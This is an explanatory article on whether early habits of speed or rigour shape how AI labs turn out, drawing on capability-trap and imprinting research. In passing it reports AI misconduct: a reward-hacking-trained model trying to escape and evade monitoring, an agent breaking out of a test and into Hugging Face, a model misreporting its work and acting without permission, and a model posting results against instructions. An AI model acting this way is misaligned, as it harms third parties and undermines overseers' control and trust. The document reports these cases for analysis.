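# Speed and rigour in AI development: whether early habits decide how labs turn out

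## What speed and rigour mean in an AI lab

An AI lab is a company or research organisation that develops AI models, the trained programs behind products such as chatbots and coding assistants. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), develop some of the most capable models of their time. Staff at every lab choose daily between moving on and checking their work again. Speed is how quickly a lab gets from an idea to a result, or from a trained model to its release. Rigour is how much checking a lab requires before people rely on a result or a system.

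One view is that these choices become habits, that the habits compound, and that a lab's first years therefore shape how safe and successful it later becomes. This view combines several claims, which are easier to separate once the reader knows what a lab's staff do each day.

### Where labs trade time for checking

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by an international group of experts, divides development into six stages: collecting data, pre-training, post-training, building the model into a product, deployment, and monitoring afterwards. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training refines that model for particular uses. The stages overlap because developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. A lab can also deploy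 a model to its own staff before releasing it to customers.

Labs also run many small experiments, and the usual shortcut is to run each one only once. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) did this in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, where they trained existing models to reason in Greek and compared training recipes by test score. The scores barely changed, so they blamed the training data and spent several weeks building five more datasets. Then they repeated one training run and changed only the random seed, a number that fixes some of the model's starting values and the order in which it sees the data. The score shifted by 7.7 points, more than any of the differences they had been trying to explain. By their count, that one extra run overturned five conclusions they had already written down. Repeating a run at the start would have been faster, but confirming even their largest effect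 would have taken about eleven runs per recipe, which they could not afford.

During training itself, rigour means checking whatever the model learns from. Much post-training now uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts practice tasks, software scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. If a flaw in the scoring lets a trick score well, training strengthens the trick (researchers call this reward hacking). In spring 2026 Anthropic was building practice tasks faster than it could check them, according to the Spanish technology site Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026). In April the company froze changes to its tasks for about a month, and its review found problems in more than 10% of them. Some human reviewers had also dismissed warnings about real faults as false alarms.

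Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that had allowed reward hacking. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its enclosure and evade monitoring. Xataka reports that the company's production models did neither in the same tests. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, adds that the model behaved no worse than an ordinary one on tasks that involved no hacking or grading. So models do learn bad conduct from faulty tasks, but the experiment used a high concentration of them, and the bad conduct was mostly limited to graded work.

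Before release, labs test a model for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking or making weapons, and some let outsiders test it too. A lab in a hurry can give those outsiders only a few days. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says a short window allows simple prompting that catches obvious faults and gives results in time for the launch date, but little confidence in those results, because testers have no time to design good tests or draw out what the model can do. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Even then, the lab may keep changing the model during those days and release a version the testers never saw. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic researchers argued in November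 2026 that tests made up of single questions can also miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

At release, the shortcut is to ship now and repair later. *A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems* (2025), which concerns identity checks rather than AI models in general, describes the temptation for a company to release an unfinished product to keep its place in a changing market. Some labs release in steps on principle and improve their safeguards as problems appear, a strategy called iterative deployment. Neither approach works well when nobody can undo the harm. A lab can switch off a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded.

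OpenAI chose the slower course in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported two reasons. Compared with its predecessor, which was less than a month old, the model was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

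Labs should be least willing to save time on monitoring models in use, which is also the easiest work to neglect. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a position paper, argues that tests before release cannot replace this monitoring, because users and attackers keep changing after the tests end. As an example, it cites the security firm CrowdStrike, which counted more than ninety organisations where attackers inserted malicious instructions into AI tools during 2025.

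A lab first needs to monitor its own tests. Until July 2026, OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, at high speed, and they produced more data than its employees could keep up with, according to *OpenAI slows AI model development after agent hacks Hugging Face during testing*, a Reuters report in The Standard. That month, an AI agent in a cybersecurity test escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, surprising OpenAI's officials.

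OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This was an easy test because the system's builders knew what had happened. A new incident in September was better evidence, because the system flagged a model in training within 15 minutes of it reaching the live internet, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

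### Routines, culture and written rules

These choices become organisational routines, which are patterns of linked actions that several people repeat until nobody has to decide on them again. Signing off a release can be a routine, as can running every experiment twice. Routines save attention and preserve know-how that nobody wrote down.

A process is path dependent when early events narrow later options and make reversal increasingly difficult. OpenAI's repairs after the Hugging Face break-in illustrate how difficult reversal can be. The company had to move its research onto better isolated systems, and Help Net Security reports that this took heavy engineering work and brought significant costs and delays. This alone does not prove path dependence, because one would also have to know that the same change would have been easier a few years earlier.

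The term safety culture comes from nuclear power. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident and expanded on it in 1988 without defining it. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that nuclear safety issues get the attention their significance warrants, "as an overriding priority". The group said a plant operator's policy should place safety above everything else, "overriding if necessary the demands of production or project schedules". It expected everyone in the industry to respond, "But this is what we do already". It also said that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically.

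Safety culture has no agreed definition. *What is safety culture?*, a page from Britain's rail safety body, RSSB, lists several rival definitions, including "The way we do things around here". For AI labs, a workable definition is the shared habits and beliefs that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety when it conflicts with other aims.

A safety framework is a lab's published set of rules for which tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. A model that reaches the "High" threshold could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold could open new routes, and needs safeguards during development as well.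 In August 2026, internal tests suggested that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might be Critical in cybersecurity. Under the framework, the company paused its internal work on the model until it met stricter controls, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports.

A lab can have a safety framework without a safety culture. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) draw on the Challenger space shuttle, the Three Mile Island reactor and the Boeing 737 MAX to argue that an organisation can complete every safety process and still drift into disaster. They add that AI labs write, carry out and enforce their own frameworks. Because their cases are all disasters, chosen for how fully investigators had documented them, they show how such drift works but, as Barkett and colleagues concede,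 not how often it ends in failure.

### Four separate claims

The view that early habits decide how labs turn out runs together four claims:

- Speed and rigour conflict: a lab that wants more of one must accept less of the other.
- Habits persist: a lab that starts out hasty or careful stays that way.
- Habits compound: the effects of an early habit grow over time.
- One kind of lab does better: either the fast ones or the careful ones come out ahead.

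Any one of these four claims could be true while the other three are false. For example, speed and rigour would conflict if every check added days of work and never saved any. Even then, labs might change their habits with each new head of research, so that no habit lasts or builds on itself, and labs that rush might spend what they gain in sales on repairs.

There is good evidence that speed and rigour conflict at some stages. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release, and concedes that its new requirements slow its releases. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But in the Greek experiment, skipping a check set the work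 back by weeks. Whether speed and rigour conflict seems to depend on the check and on how soon the fault it would have caught comes to light.

Early habits could also persist even if the other parts of the argument were false. Suppose two labs keep their founding habits for decades, and only one of them repeats every experiment. If the repeats save as much time as they take, speed and rigour don't conflict. If the gap between the labs is the same in year ten as in year one, the effects of their habits haven't compounded. And if access to chips decides which lab prospers, neither lab is better off because of its habits.

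The benefits of a habit can compound even after the habit ends. A lab might spend its first year building an excellent set of automated tests and then lose interest in testing. The tests keep saving time, which the lab uses to build more tools, so the benefit grows. Speed and rigour don't conflict in this case, because the tests make the lab both faster and more careful. The lab may still not get ahead of a rival, whose early habit of courting customers might grow in value just as fast.

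An advantage that compounds can become much larger than one that merely lasts. In a hypothetical example, a habit makes one lab 2% more productive than its rival. If that lead merely lasts, it is still 2% after five years. If the habit instead multiplies the lab's productivity relative to its rival by 1.02 every month, the lab is about 3.3 times (1.02^60) as productive after five years. Losses can compound too, as in the capability trap, a loop in which pressure for output crowds out improvement.

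Finally, careful labs could do better even without conflict, persistence or compounding. Care might take no extra time and improve results within the year, and the careful labs might be different each year and carry nothing over. The link between care and success might not even be causal. Rich labs can afford more checks and might do well anyway, in which case money is a confounder, a third factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome.

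The view about early years depends on only some of the four claims. Early habits must last or compound, and they must affect results. Speed and rigour need not conflict, because a careful start would matter even more if rigour saved time on balance.

### What "better" can refer to

Success for a lab can mean at least four things: survival and revenue, the quality of its research, the accidents it causes or avoids, and its influence on other labs.

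Delay first hurts a lab's revenue. In late November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone training its next model by at least six weeks. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei called this a substantial wait in an industry where only a few months often separate the leading American companies. Accidents are rare, may come years after the shortcut that caused them, and do part of their damage to others, as happened with Hugging Face. A company can therefore do very well financially while doing rather badly on safety. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record. Less than four months earlier, the company had disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations.

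Accident counts are also hard to compare because they depend on who investigates. A lab that searches its records thoroughly may look more dangerous than one that does not. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs. KTVU reports that Google disclosed three of its own after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal.

Similarly, a team can win readers and users with a result that would not hold up if re-tested. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-tested published methods for making small models better at mathematics. One popular test has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds more than three points. The same model's scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across random seeds. Under uniform conditions, many of the reported gains from reinforcement learning shrank or vanished, while those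 from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked examples, held up.

Influence is the hardest of the four to score. Barkett and colleagues point out that AI has no mature safety standard, so common industry practice becomes the baseline. A lab can shift that baseline towards haste or care. It might go bankrupt and still leave behind tests that everyone uses. If rivals copy a careful lab's checks, their accident records will improve too, so comparing the records will show no advantage for the lab that introduced the checks.

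## The argument that early habits compound

The view that early habits decide how a lab turns out has three premises:

1. Early habits persist.
2. The returns accumulate: the tests, tools and know-how that a lab builds this quarter change how much it can do in the next.
3. Reversal becomes more expensive: the longer a lab works in one way, the more it has to rebuild before it can work in another.

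The conclusion is that two labs that differ slightly in their first years will differ greatly later, and that the weaker one will struggle to catch up by changing its habits. This follows only if nothing larger intervenes, such as a huge investment in one lab or a new technique that makes the old tools worthless. The premises also don't establish whether speed or rigour is the better early habit, because the benefits of shipping early might compound too.

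Scholars have several explanations for why an organisation's past continues to shape it. SCOOP, a Dutch research programme, lists path dependence, imprinting and escalation of commitment (putting more into a course of action because of what one has already put in). Others have traced specific loops through which a habit reinforces itself. Most of that evidence comes from factories and one internet start-up, so applying it to AI labs takes some guesswork.

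### The capability trap

In a capability trap, pressure for output leaves less time for improvement, so capability falls and the pressure grows. Repenning and Sterman developed the theory from two improvement programmes at a carmaker in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001), and say they saw the same pattern in almost every organisation they studied.

In this argument, output is the time people spend working multiplied by their capability, meaning the usable output they produce per hour. Capability grows as people improve their tools and methods, and declines when nobody maintains them. Four feedback loops affect these quantities.

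When output falls short of its target, managers can press people to work longer hours. This "work harder" loop acts immediately. A 20% longer working week might raise output by 20%, but only while the overtime lasts.

Managers can also press people to improve the process, which is the "work smarter" loop. An hour spent finding the cause of a defect can raise the output of every later hour. But the gain is uncertain and delayed. Repenning and Sterman say the delay is a few months for something fairly simple, such as machine yield in a workshop, but can be several years or more for product development.

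Work and improvement compete for the same hours, which creates the "reinvestment" loop that strengthens whichever habit is already ahead. If improvement succeeds, people meet their targets more easily and have time to improve the process further. If managers rely on overtime instead, people eventually can't work any more hours and take the time from improvement. Capability then falls, the gap to the target widens, and people have even less time for improvement.

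The "shortcuts" loop is what usually sends it downwards. Dropping maintenance, training or documentation frees up hours immediately, while capability takes time to decay. Repenning and Sterman describe a "grace period" in which a supervisor who postpones maintenance gets higher output and lower costs, until the machines start to fail. In their simulations, working harder improves performance at first and then worsens it, while working smarter worsens it at first and then improves it.

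An AI lab can similarly neglect things like its automated tests, its records of past experiments and the quality of its training tasks. In spring 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its practice tasks, giving up a month of changes in order to work smarter.

Managers often don't notice the trap, and Repenning and Sterman use an example to explain why. Suppose a team needs six more productive hours per person each week. Under pressure, people give up two hours of breaks and web browsing, and find the other four by cutting training and improvement work. The manager sees six extra hours and credits them all to effort, overstating the gain from effort by a factor of three. When output falls months later, the manager remembers that pressure worked and applies more of it.

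Staff make this worse by hiding their shortcuts. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone overstated their progress and hoped that somebody else's defects would be found first. Managers at an AI lab rely on this kind of progress report when they decide on a release.

*Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) compares two programmes that the same executive led in one division of an American carmaker. One cut the average time to manufacture a product from about 15 days to less than one. The other tried to overhaul product development and missed most of its goals. The executive and the company's history were the same in both cases, so they don't explain the difference. The time it takes to see results might, since improvements show results much sooner on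 a factory floor than in product development. If so, a lab will find it fairly easy to keep up a check that shows benefits within the week, but hard to keep up one whose benefits take three years to appear.

The researchers chose these two programmes because one was a dramatic success and the other a dramatic failure, so the comparison cannot show how common the trap is. *The Capability Trap*, a conference paper that looks for the trap in foster care, mass transit and health care, notes that earlier empirical work had focused on manufacturing and petrochemicals. It presents the idea that the theory applies more widely as a hypothesis.

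### The speed trap

The capability trap begins with pressure to meet a target, and managers often blame that pressure on the market. But Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning (2002), in *The speed trap*, followed an internet start-up for 19 months and concluded that its need to act fast came partly from its own past emphasis on speed. Fast decisions led to commitments that required still faster decisions.

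The start-up was very probably Versity.com. Perlow spent 19 months there, according to the Harvard Gazette's *In business, silence is not golden* (2003). Four students at the University of Michigan set it up to publish free lecture notes online and sell advertising. They raised $875,000 from family and early investors and recruited note-takers at many universities. The next round of funding brought a team of professional managers and a move to Silicon Valley. The founders and the managers increasingly worked at cross-purposes, but they kept their disagreements to themselves because the business needed quick decisions and arguing would have slowed it down. The chief executive never fully voiced his doubts about the ethics of the core business. Versity, whose value had reached $125 million, bought a competitor, and then another company bought Versity. Three months later it filed for bankruptcy.

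A single failure is weak evidence, and this one came as the dotcom bubble burst. Perlow herself doubts that silence alone sank the company. Larger samples offer some support. Kownatzki, Walter and colleagues (2013), in *Corporate Control and the Speed of Strategic Business Unit Decision Making*, cite a 2005 study by the management scholar Daniel Forbes in which new ventures that decided faster were later more likely to close. They treat both results as exceptions, since most of the studies they review link fast decisions to better performance.

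An AI lab could fall into a speed trap if it promised customers a new model by June, rented chips on the strength of the expected sales, and then had to release in June to pay for the chips. The lab could reduce this pressure by no longer promising release dates, but it can do little by itself about pressure from rivals.

### Imprinting

A company can fall into either trap at any age. BP's oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, which John D. Rockefeller founded in 1886, slid into the capability trap after cost cuts in the 1980s. So the traps can explain why a bad habit lasts and grows, but not why a lab's first years would matter more than later ones. Imprinting can explain that, because it is the lasting effect of founding conditions on an organisation after those conditions have changed.

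The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe put forward the idea in a 1965 essay, though he did not use the word. A later edition, *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (2010), gives the building trade as an example. Specialised craftsmen, subcontractors and contracts with the customer took shape in European cities before the industrial revolution because those cities had dense populations, guilds to train workers, and courts that enforced contracts. After those conditions changed, Stinchcombe argues, the structure stayed because it still suited the work of building and because tradition and vested interests protected it.

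If an AI lab keeps its founding routines because they still work best, keeping them does no harm. An early choice does lasting harm only when tradition or vested interest protects a routine that has stopped working. For example, the people who built a fast release process may defend it because they would lose influence if the lab slowed it down.

Stinchcombe's account of imprinting was mainly about whole industries. He wanted to know why organisations founded in the same period resemble one another decades later. At that level, imprinting predicts that AI labs founded in the same few years will be alike, whereas the argument about early habits requires them to differ. Later researchers applied the idea to single firms and their founders. Marquis (2019), in *Theorizing Historical Processes*, reports that imprints can last for hundreds of years. *Historicizing Imprinting* more cautiously hypothesises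 that features from the founding period survive growth, new managers and new markets "in some cases".

### Hiring and promotion

Founders leave and staff turn over, so a habit can outlive them only if newcomers pick it up. Managers can pass it on by choosing people who already have it. Repenning and Sterman found that companies stuck in the capability trap promote those who rescue troubled projects at the last minute, while an engineer who prevents a crisis has no visible achievement to point to. Over time the rescuers fill senior management, and they favor people like themselves. One project leader told the researchers that he had got his own job this way.

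This kind of selection can change a company even if nobody in it changes their mind. Suppose half of a lab's junior staff prefer to move fast and half prefer to check, and that the fast ones are 1.5 times as likely to win each promotion. After three rounds of promotion, the fast ones hold 77% of the senior posts, outnumbering the careful ones by about 3.4 to one (1.5³). A careful lab could push the other way by promoting people whose projects never need rescuing, but they are harder to spot than people who rescue projects.

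Someone who dislikes releasing half-tested work is also less likely to apply to a lab known for it, and more likely to leave after joining. Those who stay may lower their standards through normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept breaches of safety norms because no disaster has yet followed.

### Technical debt

Programmers use the term technical debt for the problems that quick engineering choices cause later. The shortcut is the loan, the extra work it causes is the interest, and rewriting the code properly repays the loan.

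For example, suppose an engineer saves ten days by building a data pipeline without tests or documentation, and colleagues then lose a total of half a day every week to its faults. After 20 weeks, they have lost as much time as the engineer saved. If the lab abandons the pipeline before then, the engineer was right to take the shortcut. Much research code has a short life, so a lab can reasonably take shortcuts in an experiment that would be foolish in the system that trains all of its models.

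Debt gets harder to clear as other work comes to depend on it. If only one program uses the faulty pipeline, only that program has to change, but if 50 do, the repair has to fit all 50, and the teams that own them must interrupt their other work. This is the most direct support for the third premise, that reversal becomes harder over time. OpenAI may have been clearing this kind of debt when it moved to better isolated systems after the Hugging Face break-in.

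Repenning and Sterman describe a product development organisation that wanted to build up the opposite of debt, a "bookshelf" of reusable designs and software. Each engineer finished sooner by not documenting their work for the shelf, so it never became useful and everyone kept designing from scratch. This could happen even if everyone's code was good. Skipping the documentation made sense for each engineer's own project, but most of the resulting extra work fell on later projects.

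### A worked model

A small model shows how quickly such effects can build up. Two hypothetical labs start with a capability, C, of 1. Each spends a share of its time, s, on improvement and the rest on output, so its output in a quarter is C(1 − s). After each quarter, its capability is multiplied by 1 + 0.2s − 0.02. The 0.2 sets the return on improvement, and the 0.02 represents wear, so a lab that spends no time on improvement loses 2% of its capability every quarter. A lab that spends a tenth of its time on improvement keeps its capability constant.

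The fast lab spends 5% of its time on improvement, so its capability shrinks by 1% a quarter. The careful lab spends 20%, so its capability grows by 2% a quarter.

| Quarter | Fast lab's output | Careful lab's output | Fast lab's total so far | Careful lab's total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 3.74 | 3.30 |
| 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 6.45 | 5.95 |
| 13 | 0.84 | 1.01 | 11.64 | 11.74 |
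| 20 | 0.78 | 1.17 | 17.30 | 19.44 |

The careful lab starts to produce more per quarter than the fast lab in the seventh quarter. Its total output takes longer to catch up and passes the fast lab's only after thirteen quarters. By the end of the fifth year, the careful lab produces almost 50% more each quarter than the fast lab.

The fast lab therefore leads in total output for up to three years, and in rate of output for up to a year and a half. Both are substantial periods for a young company. Perlow observed the whole life of Versity, which lasted 19 months, or just over six quarters. By then, a careful rival with the numbers above would only just have matched the fast lab's rate of output.

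An early lead may also be worth more than the output itself, because it attracts customers and investors. Suppose the fast lab's first year attracts enough investment to raise its capability by 20%, once. The careful lab's output then overtakes after twelve quarters instead of six, because it grows while the fast lab's shrinks, but the careful lab could run out of money before then.

The result depends heavily on the invented numbers. If improvement has half the effect, 0.1 instead of 0.2, the careful lab's quarterly output overtakes the other lab's after twelve quarters, but its cumulative output does so only after 25, or more than six years.

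In the model, if the fast lab starts to spend 20% of its time on improvement after twelve quarters, its output immediately drops from 0.84 to 0.71. From then on, it grows as fast as the careful lab, but the careful lab keeps its 43% lead in capability.

A fixed target makes reversal much harder. Suppose investors insist on an output of at least 0.80 a quarter. At the start, the fast lab could have met this target while spending 20% of its time on improvement. After twelve quarters it can spare just under 10%, which no longer covers the wear. The lab is then in a capability trap, because it cannot recover without first missing its target. Repenning, Gonçalves and Black (2001) examine a similar problem, the persistence of firefighting in product development, in *Past the Tipping Point*.

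The first premise, though, is an assumption of the model. Each lab's s stays the same for five years because the model includes no way to change it. Real labs can change it at any time, at least in principle.

### Where the argument can fail

Early habits may fade. Simsek and colleagues proposed in 2015 that imprints keep changing after they form, and *Imprinting in family firms*, which summarises their work, says some grow stronger while others decay. The advantages that a habit has produced can fade too. Suppose a lab that has fallen behind hires people from its rival and reads its papers, and so closes a tenth of the remaining capability gap every quarter. More than half of the gap is gone after seven quarters, so the rival has to keep making new gains to preserve its lead.

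Rapid hiring can dilute a habit. If a lab doubles its staff every year, people from its founding period make up at most an eighth of the total after three years. Managers who hire only people like themselves can still grow a lab without changing its culture, but careful selection takes time. In a conversation published by STVP (2024), Stanford's entrepreneurship centre, the organisational researchers Robert Sutton and Huggy Rao warned against hiring as fast as possible. They described a recruiter who had to lay off 30% of a company's staff after a hiring spree, and then interviewed at AI companies that wanted her to hire people they had no work for. A lab that recruits like this probably isn't choosing people for their attitude to checking. But the story is only an anecdote, and it doesn't show that the newcomers changed how anybody worked.

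People can also reset habits on purpose, sometimes late and cheaply. The Lima refinery was more than a century old in 1994, when an equipment specialist, a training supervisor and an engineer started a programme there to escape the capability trap. They had no orders from the top. Staff played a game that simulated years of running a plant in a few hours, so that they could see maintenance raise costs before it lowered them. The refinery's own costs rose by 30% in the first six months, as the game had led staff to expect. Later, the average time between pump failures rose from 12 months to 58. Members of one team had known for eight years how to stop the plant from burning off butane. When they finally did it, the work took two weeks and $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year.

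The butane case fits poorly with the third premise, because reversing course had not become any harder. According to Repenning and Sterman, a belief that nobody had the time or resources for improvement had stopped the team.

The game came from the chemicals company DuPont, where the evidence includes a comparison group. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. The plants were not randomly assigned, so the adopters may have been better run to begin with. Repenning and Sterman also say that escapes from the trap are rare. Good habits proved just as easy to undo, as company-wide job cuts at DuPont soon weakened the programme.

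Under imprinting theory, an organisation can also take on a new imprint later, much as it did at its founding, during sensitive periods. Marquis counts going public and changing the main business among these. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 was one such period. If the theory is right, what Anthropic does in the year or two after the listing could matter as much as what it did in its first.

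Finally, speed may produce learning that compounds. Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast*, argue that in a rapidly changing market a company often cannot settle a question until it acts. A company that acts early gets its answer early and can change course if it has the money. They also argue that one hasty decision can put a company out of business when money is short and rivals are strong.

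The worked model leaves out this learning because it assumes that ordinary work teaches nothing. Suppose instead that an hour of ordinary work raises capability half as much as an hour of deliberate improvement. Both labs then grow, and the careful lab's output overtakes the other's after thirteen quarters instead of six. If both kinds of work raise capability equally, the careful lab never catches up. But some of what a fast company learns reaches its rivals. As Shepherd and colleagues point out, a second mover can watch how the market responds and avoid the first mover's mistakes.

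## The case for moving fast

The best argument for speed is that a lab can find out how a model fails by letting people use it, rather than spending months trying to imagine its failures. If that is right, the most valuable early habit is a short cycle of releasing a model, seeing how it fails and fixing it, and a lab that adopts this habit sooner will have learned more by its fifth year.

### Iterative deployment

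In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), traces the company's strategy of iterative deployment to GPT-2, a language model announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared misuse, so it released a partial version first and the full model months later. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that teams elsewhere had adopted similar staged releases, and that the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Holding the model back delayed access to it somewhat, but other groups could already build their own.

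Part of the case for moving fast is that testing has limits. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) says that a lab cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse its models, however much it tests them. OpenAI therefore releases a model to a steadily larger group through its own services, where it can watch for misuse and change the safeguards. It still tests its models first. It spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, and said that later models might need longer.

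OpenAI's best example comes from internal use, not a public release. In 2026 it let some of its staff use a new model that could work on a problem for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model took unwanted actions that the company's tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions. When it then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

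This is good evidence that use reveals faults that tests miss. It is weaker evidence for fast public release, since the users were OpenAI's own staff and the company could withdraw access. Even so, the model posted a result on a public website against its instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already used the method in their own work. The method was only a better way to train a small language model, so posting it did no obvious harm, but a leaked secret would have been just as hard to take back.

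OpenAI also argues that society needs time to adjust. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) says that a gradual transition lets people and governments see what AI does, adapt the economy and write rules. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, compare AI with the car, which became broadly beneficial only because societies added seat belts, driving licences, traffic laws and crash tests. Societies would have struggled to design good versions of these before cars were on the road. But this argument supports small steps, which can still come too quickly. If a government needs two years to write a rule and a new model appears every two months, twelve new models will have appeared by the time the rule is finished.

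Finally, early mistakes can do less damage because the models are weaker. How much a lab also learns from them depends on how AI improves. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) says the company once expected a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. Before such a jump, a lab could only practise, by treating weak models with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI now expects a series of gradually better systems, where a lab can learn from each one how to make the next one safe, and it concludes that deployment helps safety.

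In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) supports iterative deployment for now but doubts that gradual progress makes it safe indefinitely. Even if capability rises smoothly, it can reach a level at which an old safeguard stops working. For example, a monitor might work on every model until one is capable enough to evade it. OpenAI partly agrees, since it calls lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive.

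### How quickly faults disappear

A simple calculation shows why short cycles are attractive. Suppose that each release lets a lab find and remove 10% of the faults that remain. If the lab releases every four weeks, it makes 13 releases in a year and is left with about 25% of its original faults (0.9^13). If it releases once a quarter, it is left with about 66% (0.9^4). Other assumptions give very different results:

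| Assumption | Faults left after 13 releases | Faults left after 4 releases |
|---|---|---|
| Each release removes 10% of remaining faults | 25% | 66% |
| Each release removes 10% of the faults people can notice, but half of all faults go unnoticed | 63% | 83% |
| Each release removes 10% of remaining faults, but adds new ones equal to 10% of the original number | 100% | 100% |
| Every four weeks of use removes 10% of remaining faults, however many releases there are | 25% | 25% |

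Users may never notice slightly wrong advice from a model, though they notice a crash immediately. Repairs can also break other things, and a release with many new features brings many new faults. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, made a similar point in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). He said iterative deployment works best when a developer releases very often and changes little each time, and he doubted this would be practical for OpenAI because some of its new systems could differ greatly from the old ones.

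If faults come to light through time in use, a lab that releases quarterly will find about as many in a year as one that releases every four weeks, because each of its releases gets more than three times as much use. The faster lab still has the advantage of repairing each fault sooner.

The calculation also assumes that the lab can recover from every fault. Suppose each release has a 1% chance of causing irreversible harm. A lab that makes 13 releases a year then has a 12% chance of causing it that year, and a lab that makes four has a 4% chance. Smaller releases may each be less risky, which would narrow the gap.

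SpaceX shows how well this way of learning can work when the assumptions hold. Its first rocket, the Falcon 1, failed three times. In March 2006 a fuel leak started a fire. A year later, propellant sloshing in the upper stage sent the rocket out of control. In August 2008 the two stages collided just after they separated, because a new engine kept pushing for a moment after it shut down. SpaceX added a slightly longer wait before separation, and eight weeks later the rocket reached orbit. That December, NASA gave the company a $1.6 billion contract to carry cargo to the International Space Station.

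The larger Falcon 9 also failed, losing a cargo spacecraft in 2015 and exploding on the launch pad with a satellite aboard in 2016. From 2017 it flew more than 300 times before its next launch failure, in July 2024.

A rocket failure is obvious, instruments record what went wrong, and an uncrewed flight puts few people at risk. The Falcon 9 had flown more than 80 times before it first carried astronauts in 2020, whereas a popular AI product may have millions of users on its first day. SpaceX was also lucky. Musk had planned to pay for about three launches, so a fourth failure might have finished the company, and people would now cite it as a warning against haste.

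### Speed as a company habit

In *Speed as a Habit*, Dave Girouard extends the argument from releases to everything a company does. He ran Google's business-software division before becoming chief executive of Upstart, a personal finance company. He claims that, all else being equal, the fastest company in any market will win. He thinks people can make speed a habit, like exercise, and that the whole organisation gets faster once it rewards and promotes those who do. Repenning and Sterman found that promotion spread bad habits in a similar way at companies stuck in the capability trap.

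Girouard says that before people discuss a decision, they should settle how much time it deserves, who needs to contribute and when they will have an answer. He thinks the vast majority of decisions deserve no more than ten minutes. He recalls that Google took half an hour to price its office software at $50 per employee per year. He also advises managers to keep asking why a task can't be done sooner, and to look for people who are waiting for each other unnecessarily.

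One of his examples is about checking. Upstart's staff lost a lot of time wondering whether their plans were legal, until the company's lawyers gave them a simple list of dos and don'ts. The legal standard stayed the same, but work sped up because people knew what it was.

Girouard makes an exception for decisions that are hard to reverse or would be too damaging to get wrong, though he believes very few are irreversible. His co-founder sometimes insists on waiting 24 hours before a big decision, which he says has saved them several times. This exception may matter more for an AI lab than the general rule of deciding quickly, because a lab that settles most things in ten minutes has to recognise when a decision needs a month, such as whether to let people download a powerful model. Girouard offers anecdotes about successful companies and no data, but most studies of fast decision-making link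 it to better performance.

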